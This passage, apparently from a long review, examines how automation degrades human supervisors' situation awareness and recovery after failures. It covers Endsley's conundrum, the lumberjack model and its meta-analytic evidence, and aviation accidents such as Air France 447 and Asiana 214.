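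Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in mental workload, however, which doesn't fit well with the idea that drivers stop paying attention because automation leaves them too little to do. Watching a machine may be tiring in itself, and Endsley's slides cite earlier work in which people who only monitored reported a high workload. Or drivers may use whatever capacity the automation frees to look at their phones. Or real differences may have been lost in the average, since individual studies had found workload to be lower, unchanged or higher. The analysis also didn't test what drivers knew, and somebody who glances away for two seconds on an empty motorway may not have lost track of anything. Still, its evidence that people monitor less when a machine is driving is hard to dismiss, especially with so many studies on real roads.

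### Missing feedback

An overseer can also monitor diligently and still lack information that used to come from doing the task. A helmsman who has to hold more and more rudder to stay on course knows that something is pushing the ship, while an officer who only checks the heading sees no change.

Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific. (They call the airline Air China and date the incident to 1989, but it was a China Airlines flight in February 1985.) The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, so the crew did not feel the aircraft pulling to one side, as they would have if flying by hand, and didn't realize how much correction it needed. When the autopilot could no longer cope, the aircraft rolled out of control and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

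Silence is a particularly bad form of feedback, because a working system with nothing to report sounds the same as one that has failed. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit because the crew had not set the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. The automatic system that should have warned them had failed, and they could not tell this from its silence. All but one of the people on board died.

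A subtler fault at Cali was that the displays showed the route as an equally clear magenta line whether or not the crew had programmed it correctly. Endsley calls this a "false world". The display showed no terrain, so the pilots knew their altitude but could not see directly how it compared with the mountains. They could have checked the route against a paper chart, but that took time, the chart and the computer sometimes used different names for the same point, and crews under pressure tend to believe the display.

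The designer is more clearly responsible for this loss than for any other in Endsley's account, because adding terrain to a map doesn't require changing how human attention works.

### Doing and watching

Endsley thinks that an overseer who watches conscientiously and has all the information on the screen will still understand the situation less well than someone doing the task, because deciding what to do forces people to relate the facts to each other. For example, two officers may both be able to report that a ship bears 040 degrees at four miles, but the one who has to choose the turn has also compared the ship's track with the position of a shoal.

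This is difficult to isolate because automation usually changes monitoring and feedback as well. Endsley and Kiris tried to isolate it in a 1995 experiment. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend a decision. They worked at the five levels of control described earlier, and the displays gave the same information at each level. Endsley and Kiris measured the participants' awareness by asking them factual questions. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

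Participants who had been working with the automation took longer to decide after the failure, and slower decisions were associated with lower awareness. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. When questioned, people working with automation could report the basic facts (perception, in Endsley's three levels of awareness) about as well as those working manually, but they were worse at saying what the facts meant for the journey (comprehension).

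Endsley and Kiris blamed passive processing, largely by ruling out other explanations. Participants had not missed facts, as they should have if they had stopped monitoring. Feedback could not be the reason because the displays were the same. The remaining explanation was the difference between working out a decision and looking at one already made.

Elimination supports this conclusion only if every alternative has been ruled out, and at least one remains. People who let an expert system choose for a while have also had less recent practice at choosing, which could slow them down after a failure regardless of what they understood. The effect was also a delay, which matters far less on a car journey than for a ship twenty minutes from a collision.

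In a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre. They worked at the ten levels of Endsley and Kaber's scale, and in some trials the computer stopped helping three times, for a minute each. The students were slowest to recover at levels that let them line up tasks in advance for the computer to carry out, even though at some of these levels they had chosen every task themselves. Making the decisions was evidently not enough for a quick recovery if they had made them some time ago and the machine was still working through the list. An officer who planned the whole route in port is in much the same position.

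Automation does not always reduce operators' awareness. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes two experiments with a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 101 psychology students ran the plant manually, with intermediate automation, with automation they could switch on for chosen tasks, or fully automatically. Awareness did not differ between the levels. The researchers suspected that the students had too little training and that the plant needed such constant adjustment that nobody had a good overview. In the second, which used a revised simulator, more automation improved performance in normal running but worsened awareness and performance after a fault.

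The suspicion is plausible, and it matches Bainbridge's point that automation can help people who are overloaded. Doing a task by hand keeps people informed only if it leaves them time to think. In the second experiment, operators who decided which tasks to delegate were no better informed than those with a fixed intermediate level of automation, a disappointing result for anyone who hopes that choice keeps people engaged.

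### The automation conundrum

Together, these effects produce the automation conundrum. As engineers make a system more reliable, its overseers see fewer failures, trust it more and give their attention to other work. As the system takes on more functions, they make fewer decisions and understand the situation less well. When it does fail, they are therefore less prepared than the overseers of a less reliable, less automated system would have been.

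By Endsley's figures, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would experience fewer than two disengagements a year at the 2017 rate of Waymo's test cars. Most people would stop expecting something so rare, but it would still happen much too often for a driver to sleep safely.

The conundrum does not imply that better automation makes a system more dangerous overall. The number of uncaught failures is the number of failures multiplied by the share that the overseer misses. Better automation reduces the number of failures but increases the share missed. The invented figures below show how these effects can combine.

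| Automation | Failures in 10,000 voyages | Share the overseer misses | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Fails half as often | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Fails a tenth as often | 10 | 70% | 7 |

The system that fails half as often is worse than the existing one because the overseer misses four times as large a share of its failures, so twice as many go uncaught. The system that fails a tenth as often is better even if the overseer catches very few of its failures, and it would be no worse than the existing system if the overseer caught none. A new system is safer only if failures fall by a larger factor than the share missed rises, so a modest improvement in reliability can be more dangerous than a large one.

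This sum treats all failures as equally serious and equally easy to catch. Engineers tend to fix the common, well-understood failures first, so the remaining ones may be stranger and harder for a person to deal with. If so, the bottom row would look worse than shown.

### The oversight model

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley arranged these influences into the Human-Autonomy System Oversight model. In this model, how well a person oversees the system and intervenes depends on their situation awareness. That awareness depends on where they direct their attention, how engaged they are in the task, and how well they understand the automation.

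How closely people watch an automated system depends on how much they trust it and what else they have to do. They trust a reliable, robust system more, so they pay less attention to it. How engaged operators are depends on how much of the work designers automate, whether the division of work changes during operation, and whether operators give detailed commands or only goals. These choices also affect operators' workload, which competes for their attention. The interface affects awareness more directly, by showing or hiding what the system is doing and helping people learn how it behaves.

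When a shipping company buys a more reliable system, the officer's job changes even if the displays and procedures stay the same. Giving the officer extra duties because the ship now steers itself undermines the monitoring the company is counting on. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants monitored very well when they had no other tasks, but less well when they did.

The model is better at listing influences than at predicting results. It contains no quantities, so a designer cannot use it to work out how much a clearer display would make up for greater trust. The lack of quantities also makes the model hard to refute. If awareness falls as automation increases, the model explains it, and if awareness stays the same, as in the first Idaho experiment, someone can point to workload or the interface. To test the model properly, a researcher would have to predict beforehand which influence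 will outweigh the others.

### Is lost awareness a cause or a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic objection in their 2004 paper *Human Factors and Folk Models*. They argued that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness replace one vague description with another and explain very little. Suppose an officer fails to notice a fishing boat and hits it, and an investigator concludes that the officer had lost situation awareness. When asked how they know, the investigator answers that the officer failed to notice the boat, which is what the loss of situation awareness was supposed to explain.

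Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator knows which of a hundred facts turned out to matter. Endsley reviewed airliner accidents from 1989 to 1992 and reports in her slides that problems with situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of those involving human error. Figures like this rest on broad categories. Endsley's classification of accidents from the period, reproduced by Gawron, includes misreading something, forgetting it, misunderstanding how the aircraft works, and failing to foresee that the fuel would run out. Few human errors fall outside such a list, so the 88% is weak evidence that awareness was the problem.

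In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that researchers can measure awareness, workload and trust, that many experiments had done so, and that all three are distinct from performance. The distinction is useful in practice because an officer who didn't see the fishing boat needs a different remedy from one who saw it and handled the ship badly.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is hard to answer when somebody infers lost awareness from an accident report, but it is much weaker against Endsley and Kiris, who asked people what they knew and timed their decisions separately. The 1993 complacency experiment falls in between. It measured missed failures, but "complacency" is an interpretation of them. Its finding that people missed failures only when they had other tasks would be just as interesting without that label.

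If situation awareness is distinct from performance, it should predict performance without matching it perfectly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between the two. Psychologists often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate. At that strength, differences in awareness would account for about 9% of the variation in performance, and skill, decisions, luck and measurement error would account for the rest. A moderate association is enough to reject the idea that awareness is just another name for performance, but it is much weaker than one might expect given how central awareness is to Endsley's model.

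An association between awareness and performance does not show that awareness causes good performance. More skilled operators probably know more about the situation and also handle it better. A stronger test would be to tell half the overseers the facts they had missed, just before the automation fails, and see whether they recover faster than the others. Of the seven influences the meta-analysis examined, the type of task was most strongly associated with awareness, which is a reason for care in applying results from students and coloured boxes to officers and ships. Jamieson and Skraaning report a "frustrating discrepancy" between what models of human-automation interaction predict and what they observe.

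## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

The lumberjack model holds that a higher degree of automation helps more while the automation works and does more harm when it fails, as Wickens (2021) told an audience at NASA in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. The name comes from a remark that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. Unlike Endsley's oversight model, the lumberjack model makes a claim narrow enough for an experiment to contradict.

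The model makes four predictions. As the degree of automation rises:

- Routine performance improves. This is how well the person and the machine do together while the automation works.
- The person's workload falls.
- The person's situation awareness gets worse.
- Return-to-manual performance gets worse. This is how well the person does the task after the automation has failed.

The loss of awareness is supposed to explain the poor recovery. Suppose one officer has a system that ranks nearby ships by danger, and another has a system that also chooses and makes the turn. The second officer should have an easier watch, but should take longer to find a safe turn if both systems fail with a crossing ship four miles away. If the second officer found one just as quickly, that would be evidence against the model.

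Endsley's conundrum also covers reliability, but the lumberjack model is mainly about how much the automation does, so an experimenter can test it by varying the degree of automation while keeping reliability constant.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that a fair test must also cause a failure in the automation whose degree the experimenter varied. They make this point in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation), a 2020 reply to critics who had tested professional operators. If a valve sticks instead, while a computer that guides operators through the repair keeps working, more automation may well help them.

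### What thirty students did with ten levels

Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment measured all four things. Students had to eliminate coloured boxes, which moved at different speeds, before they reached the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for the boxes they eliminated and penalties for those that got through. Kaber and Endsley explain that there were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students had to decide which to let go. Each student did four ten-minute trials, two with automation failures and two with pauses for questions about the situation.

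The effect of automation depended on which function the computer took over. The students dealt with many more boxes when it helped carry out their choices than when they worked by hand. They did best at two of the lowest levels of automation, where they still worked out the strategy alone. When the computer helped generate options, they dealt with fewer boxes. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, sharing that function was worse than leaving it entirely to either the students or the computer. Kaber and Endsley suspected that sharing it overloaded the students.

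Letting the computer select among the options made little difference to performance, but it lowered workload and improved the students' understanding of which boxes were urgent and how far along each one was. The lumberjack model predicts the opposite effect on awareness. The result is also hard to reconcile with Endsley's own view that people understand a situation better when they make the decisions, although students who no longer had to choose had more time to look.

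Recovery time did not track the level numbers either. Students were slowest to regain control at the levels with advance queuing, which were as far apart as level 3 (batch processing) and level 8 (automated decision making). The mismatch is partly due to the scale, on which a higher number does not always mean more automation. With ten levels and only thirty students, the experiment could easily have missed differences between neighbouring levels.

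### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments to look for a general pattern. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, and 14 of them included students as participants. The group converted the results into ranks because the experiments measured very different things, from tracking errors to the time taken to find a fault.

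For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by performance, treating two as tied unless their difference was statistically significant. Finally, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition in every pair did better, −1 if it always did worse, and 0 if there was no overall trend.

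Suppose an experiment compares manual work, a low degree of automation and a high degree of automation. After a failure, the high-degree group is significantly slower than the other two, which do not differ. Performance is worse with more automation in two of the three pairs of groups, and the third pair is tied. Tau is therefore −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −0.82, where 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation and 2 is the number that differ in performance.

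The group averaged these values, counting every experiment equally, and tested whether each average differed from zero.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

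All four averages are in the predicted direction. The group concluded that the results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack hypothesis, but was more cautious about awareness.

That claim is too strong, except for routine performance. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The critical values printed with the results, which a test statistic must exceed to be significant, are for a 10% significance level, but the asterisks marking significant results use the usual 5%. At 5%, the effect on routine performance is clearly significant, and the effect on return-to-manual performance is also significant (2.18 against a critical value of 1.86). The effect on awareness is just short of significance (1.809 against 1.812).

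The workload result is not statistically significant even at the 10% level. Its test statistic of 1.28 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, so the reported 0.056 looks like a mistake.

The meta-analysis may contain a second mistake that works against the model. It scores Endsley and Kaber's experiment as showing much higher workload with more automation (a tau of 0.804), but their abstract reports lower workload when the computer selected the options. If the sign is wrong, correcting it changes the average for workload to about −0.38, which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

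The evidence on recovery comes from only nine experiments. More automation made recovery worse in five of them, made practically no difference in three and made it better in one. Leaving out the most negative experiment weakens the average effect to −0.25, which is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. A two-tailed test of all nine, which allows for the possibility that automation helps recovery, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

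The results are more consistent when routine performance and recovery are compared within the same experiment. More automation helped routine performance more than recovery in every experiment that measured both, except one where it affected neither. But this does not show that automation makes recovery harder, because the same pattern would appear if automation helped routine performance and had no effect on recovery.

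Ranks also discard the size of an effect. In a two-condition experiment, a statistically significant delay counts as −1 whether it lasts one second or one minute, and an experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as 0. A tau of −0.337 therefore does not measure how much more slowly people recover.

The group also weakened the awareness result by counting errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness alongside scores from factual questions. That comes close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. Wickens himself later called the awareness effect weak and added that its correlation with poor recovery does not show that one causes the other.

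### From analysis to choice

The group also examined why some experiments showed a stronger trade-off than others. The strength seemed to depend on whether an experiment compared automation that analyses the situation with automation that chooses what to do. The number of tasks, the participants' experience and the type of display made no visible difference.

On a ship, this boundary lies between a display that ranks other vessels by danger and a system that selects a turn. The proposed reason is the generation effect, in which people remember things better if they produced them. An officer who chose the last three turns should remember what each turn was meant to avoid.

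In the six experiments that crossed the boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Across all the experiments that measured return-to-manual performance, the average was −0.34.

Only two of the six experiments measured recovery, with values of −0.816 and −1, so the −0.90 is less convincing than it looks. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The group found the pattern by searching through several possible explanations, which makes a chance result more likely. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis, but two experiments are too few to support a design rule.

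A robotic-arm experiment that Wickens describes gives it some more support. People at the University of Michigan operated a simulated NASA arm, using three camera views to move it to a target without hitting a table or entering a forbidden zone. Some worked manually, others followed a guidance line on the display, and in a third condition an autopilot followed the line for them.

The participants practised for several hours with perfect automation and then completed six trials without a fault. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the guidance line led into the table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot had produced the best performance in routine trials but produced the worst on this one. The guidance line had improved on manual control in routine trials and did very little harm when it failed.

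The boundary hypothesis predicts this, but loss of awareness is not the only possible reason. Someone following the line by hand has to make each movement towards the table and can stop by hesitating, whereas the autopilot keeps going until somebody intervenes. The officer at the veto level also has to intervene to stop the system.

### Air traffic simulations since then

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer and larger experiment, in which 204 students at the University of Western Australia directed simulated air traffic. The students had to keep aircraft from coming within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether the aircraft would get too close. For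 the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet.

Each student faced 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions. The automation handled 24 and missed six without warning. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. At 510 knots, a typical jet speed, an aircraft flies about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required separation.

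The difference in response times was a little under half a standard deviation. If the times were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen student with less automation would be faster than one with more automation about 63% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness or how well students detected conflicts while the automation worked, so their experiment supports the prediction about recovery but provides little evidence about the complete trade-off.

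Too much work seems to have been a bigger problem than too little, at least in this task. When students rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict the automation missed. This complicates the idea that people recover badly because automation leaves them with too little to do.

The automation in this experiment failed once every fifteen minutes on average, so students had good reason to keep checking it. Wickens expects people to respond worst to the first failure, which surprises them. Another experiment at the same university, also published in 2025, tested this with 192 participants and a single failure. Some participants had only the highlighting, some had only automatic conflict resolution, and the rest had both.

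The results fit the lumberjack model poorly. Among participants with one kind of automation, the share who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting, the lower degree of automation, than with automatic resolution. The researchers concluded that people had relied on the highlighting to know where to look, so when a dangerous pair was not highlighted, nothing drew their attention to it.

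When only the automatic resolution failed, participants who had both highlighting and automatic resolution noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had automatic resolution alone, because the highlighting still pointed to the conflict. When both failed together, participants with both missed the failure more often than those with automatic resolution alone.

The two experiments may have produced different results because the automation failed more often in one than in the other. Students who had already seen the highlighting miss several conflicts would have learned to check the other aircraft too. Neither experiment varied the number of failures to test this. Still, the second result is a good reason not to assume that aids that only analyse the situation are safe. An officer whose display marks dangerous ships in red may stop looking at the grey ones.

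No newer synthesis has settled the question. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of automation that changes how much it does during operation, and found a modest benefit for awareness and the handling of failures. Those studies did not compare different fixed degrees of automation.

### Working out which degree is best

Even if the lumberjack model is right, the lowest degree of automation is not necessarily the best choice. Automation helps in every hour that it works, and the additional harm comes only when it fails. A simple way to compare the two is:

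**net benefit per hour = B − p × C**

Here, *B* is the benefit of automation over manual work in a routine hour, *p* is the probability of a failure in an hour, and *C* is the average added cost per failure when a person supervises the task instead of doing it. If supervision leads to one extra $8 million accident in every hundred failures, *C* is $80,000.

The table applies this to three ship systems, using invented figures. The last three columns show the net benefit per hour at different failure rates.

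| System | Benefit per hour (*B*) | Added cost of a failure (*C*) | One failure in 500 hours | One in 2,000 hours | One in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks dangerous ships | $10 | $2,000 | **$6** | $9 | $9.80 |
| Turns with the officer's consent | $25 | $20,000 | −$15 | **$15** | $23 |
| Turns by itself | $40 | $80,000 | −$120 | $0 | **$32** |

At one failure in 500 hours, only the ranking is better than manual work. The consent system becomes the best choice when failures are rarer than one in 1,200 hours, and letting the ship turn by itself becomes best when they are rarer than one in 4,000. The trade-off between routine performance and recovery exists in every column, but it matters less as failures become rarer.

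However, this calculation keeps *C* fixed, whereas Endsley's conundrum implies that *C* rises with reliability. Suppose that at one failure in 10,000 hours the added cost is $300,000 for the ship that turns by itself and $50,000 for the consent system. Their net benefits are then $10 and $20 an hour, so the consent system is best again. To choose correctly, a designer has to know how quickly people get worse at recovering as failures become rarer.

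Rank correlations show only whether recovery got better or worse, so they cannot provide that number. A delay in seconds is more useful, but someone still has to convert it into a risk of collision. A twelve-second delay hardly matters to an officer with twenty minutes to act, but it could matter a great deal in a crowded strait.

The failure rate is also hard to establish. The table gives all three systems the same rate, although a system that does more has more ways to fail. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, an engineer would need to see it run for about 30,000 hours without failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous operation. A major software update during that time would arguably mean restarting the count.

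## What has aviation learned?

Flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers only larger jets and sorts them into four generations by cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages.

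| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (to 1981) |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic thrust | 1.11 (to 2008) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warnings | 0.14 (to 2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (to 2025) |

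Automation doesn't account for all of this improvement. The top two rows come from earlier decades, and engines, air traffic control and weather forecasts have also improved since then. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. It also makes most of the aircraft in the bottom row, so it has an interest in that result. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both figures cover the same ten years, but the older jets may fly for different airlines on different routes.

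In the United States, advanced autopilots spread to about half the airline fleet between 1983 and 1996, but the crash rate hardly changed. It fell in the following years, when airlines were teaching crews how automation can mislead them. Airlines were also installing better terrain warnings during this period, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The kind of automation also matters. Airbus reports that fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in third-generation aircraft than in the second generation, and that fatal losses of control were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. A terrain warning gives pilots information they didn't have and leaves them flying. The fourth generation's protections stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. Neither adds much to what the pilot has to supervise, whereas an autopilot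 or a flight management system does.

### Mode awareness

A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, describes a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently in different modes. Mode awareness is knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next.

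Nadine Sarter and David Woods did much of the early research. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied pilots' experiences with the flight management system and tested in an experiment how well pilots understood it and kept track of it. Training and airline flying made pilots proficient in standard operations, but in some situations even experienced pilots had trouble following what the system was doing. They also had gaps in their understanding of how it worked. Sarter and Woods partly blamed displays that hid the system's workings.

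Designers add modes because they are useful, but Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* that every extra mode gives the supervisor more to learn and keep track of.

A wrong setting probably contributed to a crash near Strasbourg in January 1992, when an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on approach and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The A320's pilots used the same knob to set either a descent angle or a descent rate, depending on the mode. The display read −3.3 for an angle of 3.3 degrees and −33 for a rate of 3,300 feet a minute. Endsley lists the crash as a possible mode awareness error, in which the crew set the rate when they meant to set the angle.

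At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree descent loses about 820 feet a minute. At 3,300 feet a minute, it would descend four times as fast and lose 1,000 feet in 18 seconds instead of 73.

The accident is good evidence that the display was confusing, but weaker evidence of what the crew knew, because both pilots died and we can only infer what they believed about the mode. The mode was one clue to the steep descent, but the altimeter and the vertical speed indicator would also have shown it. A ground proximity warning, which the aircraft lacked, might have saved it even if the crew had never discovered their mistake.

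Better evidence comes from watching where pilots look. Mumaw (2000) describes an experiment in which 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots from two American airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator while equipment tracked their eyes. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the results in 2007. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode indications. They often didn't check a mode they had selected or notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they looked at the right indication but didn't work out what it meant for the flight, and a brighter mode display would not help much with that.

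### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. It was a fourth-generation aircraft, and in normal operation its computers would have prevented the stall that caused the crash.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The aircraft measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. The timeline comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

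| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit for a rest. Two copilots remain, cruising at 35,000 feet. |
| 02:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot on the right takes the controls and raises the nose. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". The nose rises to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. |
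| After 02:10:25 | The other copilot points out that they are climbing and asks several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowers the nose a little, but the climb continues. |
| 02:10:36 | The left airspeed display works again, after 29 seconds. It reads 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
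| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall warning stops. |
| After 02:12:15 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The stall warning starts again. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The climb used up the speed the aircraft needed. From its cruising speed, the aircraft would lose about 80 knots of true airspeed in a 3,000-foot climb if the engines only balanced drag. BEA thinks a better understanding of this exchange of speed for height would have helped the copilots see that they had to descend.

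The crew noticed the failure straight away and said within eleven seconds that they had lost the airspeed, so careless monitoring beforehand doesn't explain the crash. They failed to connect the loss with the procedure for it, although both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning.

BEA gives several possible reasons. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have drowned it out. The flight director's steering cues came back on and indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said "I have the impression we have speed". He may also have believed the aircraft couldn't stall. Losing the airspeed data had switched off its stall protection, and the other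 copilot had read out the change, but the pilot flying may not have taken it in.

The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft was very slow, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that he had made things worse.

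The accident supports Endsley's distinction between perceiving a fact and understanding it, but it is much weaker evidence that years of supervising an autopilot caused the misunderstanding. Poor knowledge of high-altitude flight could have had the same result in a crew that had flown by hand all night. Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and had often doubted the stall warning, without crashing. BEA inferred the copilots' beliefs from what they said and how they moved the controls, and it presents many of its explanations as possibilities.

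The captain is a clearer case of someone out of the loop. He had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he returned to the cockpit 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and had missed the climb. The aircraft was again passing the altitude at which he had left it, and his colleagues told him they had lost control and didn't understand why. He had less than three minutes to find out what had happened and recover.

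BEA also criticizes the designers' assumption that crews would recognize an approaching stall and recall the response within seconds, even though a pilot is unlikely to meet one more than a few times in a career. The same assumption is easy to make about any rare failure that a supervisor is supposed to catch.

### Asiana 214

On a clear day in July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and hit the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying had selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle. This put the automatic thrust into a "hold" mode in which it no longer controlled the speed, but he believed it would still add power if the aircraft became too slow. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target.

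The evidence for a wrong belief about the automation is stronger than at Strasbourg, because the pilots survived and investigators could interview them. Such a belief explains why the pilot flying expected the automation to maintain the speed, but it doesn't explain why none of the three pilots in the cockpit acted in time on the airspeed displayed in front of them. The US National Transportation Safety Board also blamed fatigue, inadequate training and the complexity of Boeing's system.

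### Which skills fade?

One possible explanation for accidents like these is that pilots have forgotten how to fly. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with varying amounts of automation. A copilot working with the experimenters carried out orders but offered no advice.

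The pilots could still control the aircraft well, although 14 of the 16 said they never practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When they flew this way in the simulator, they made few serious errors. On the approach, none strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

Speed control after an abandoned landing was a surprising exception. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they steered by hand and the automation controlled the thrust, but only 2 of 32 when they controlled both. Casner and colleagues saw a similar but statistically insignificant difference during the arrival. They suspected a problem with the automatic thrust, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off. The Asiana pilot was also steering by hand with automatic thrust, so partial automation can be harder to manage than none.

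The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate with radio beacons, as they had all once learned. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, but four failed to set the course printed on the chart for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot finished without such an error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

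The experimenters then made instruments fail, with the usual automatic alerts secretly switched off.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the problem | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeeds were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

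Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. In the airspeed failure, which resembled the one on Air France 447, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the 16 set off the warning four or more times, and three set it off ten or more times.

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills last if pilots learned them well, while navigation and diagnosis fade without practice. A 1971 study they cite found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. But their own experiment didn't measure fading directly, because they had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unusual failures. Three of the 16 didn't recall considerable practice at it in their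 original training, and those who now practised it at their airlines did no better.

Roughly every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Under full automation, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56), though with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The result fits the idea that following along with the automation preserves skills, but it could also mean that less attentive people both daydream and make mistakes.

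A ship's officer who has supervised an automatic system for years may therefore still steer well by hand. The officer is more likely to have trouble working out a position without the electronic chart or deciding which of two conflicting instruments to believe.

### When the advice is wrong

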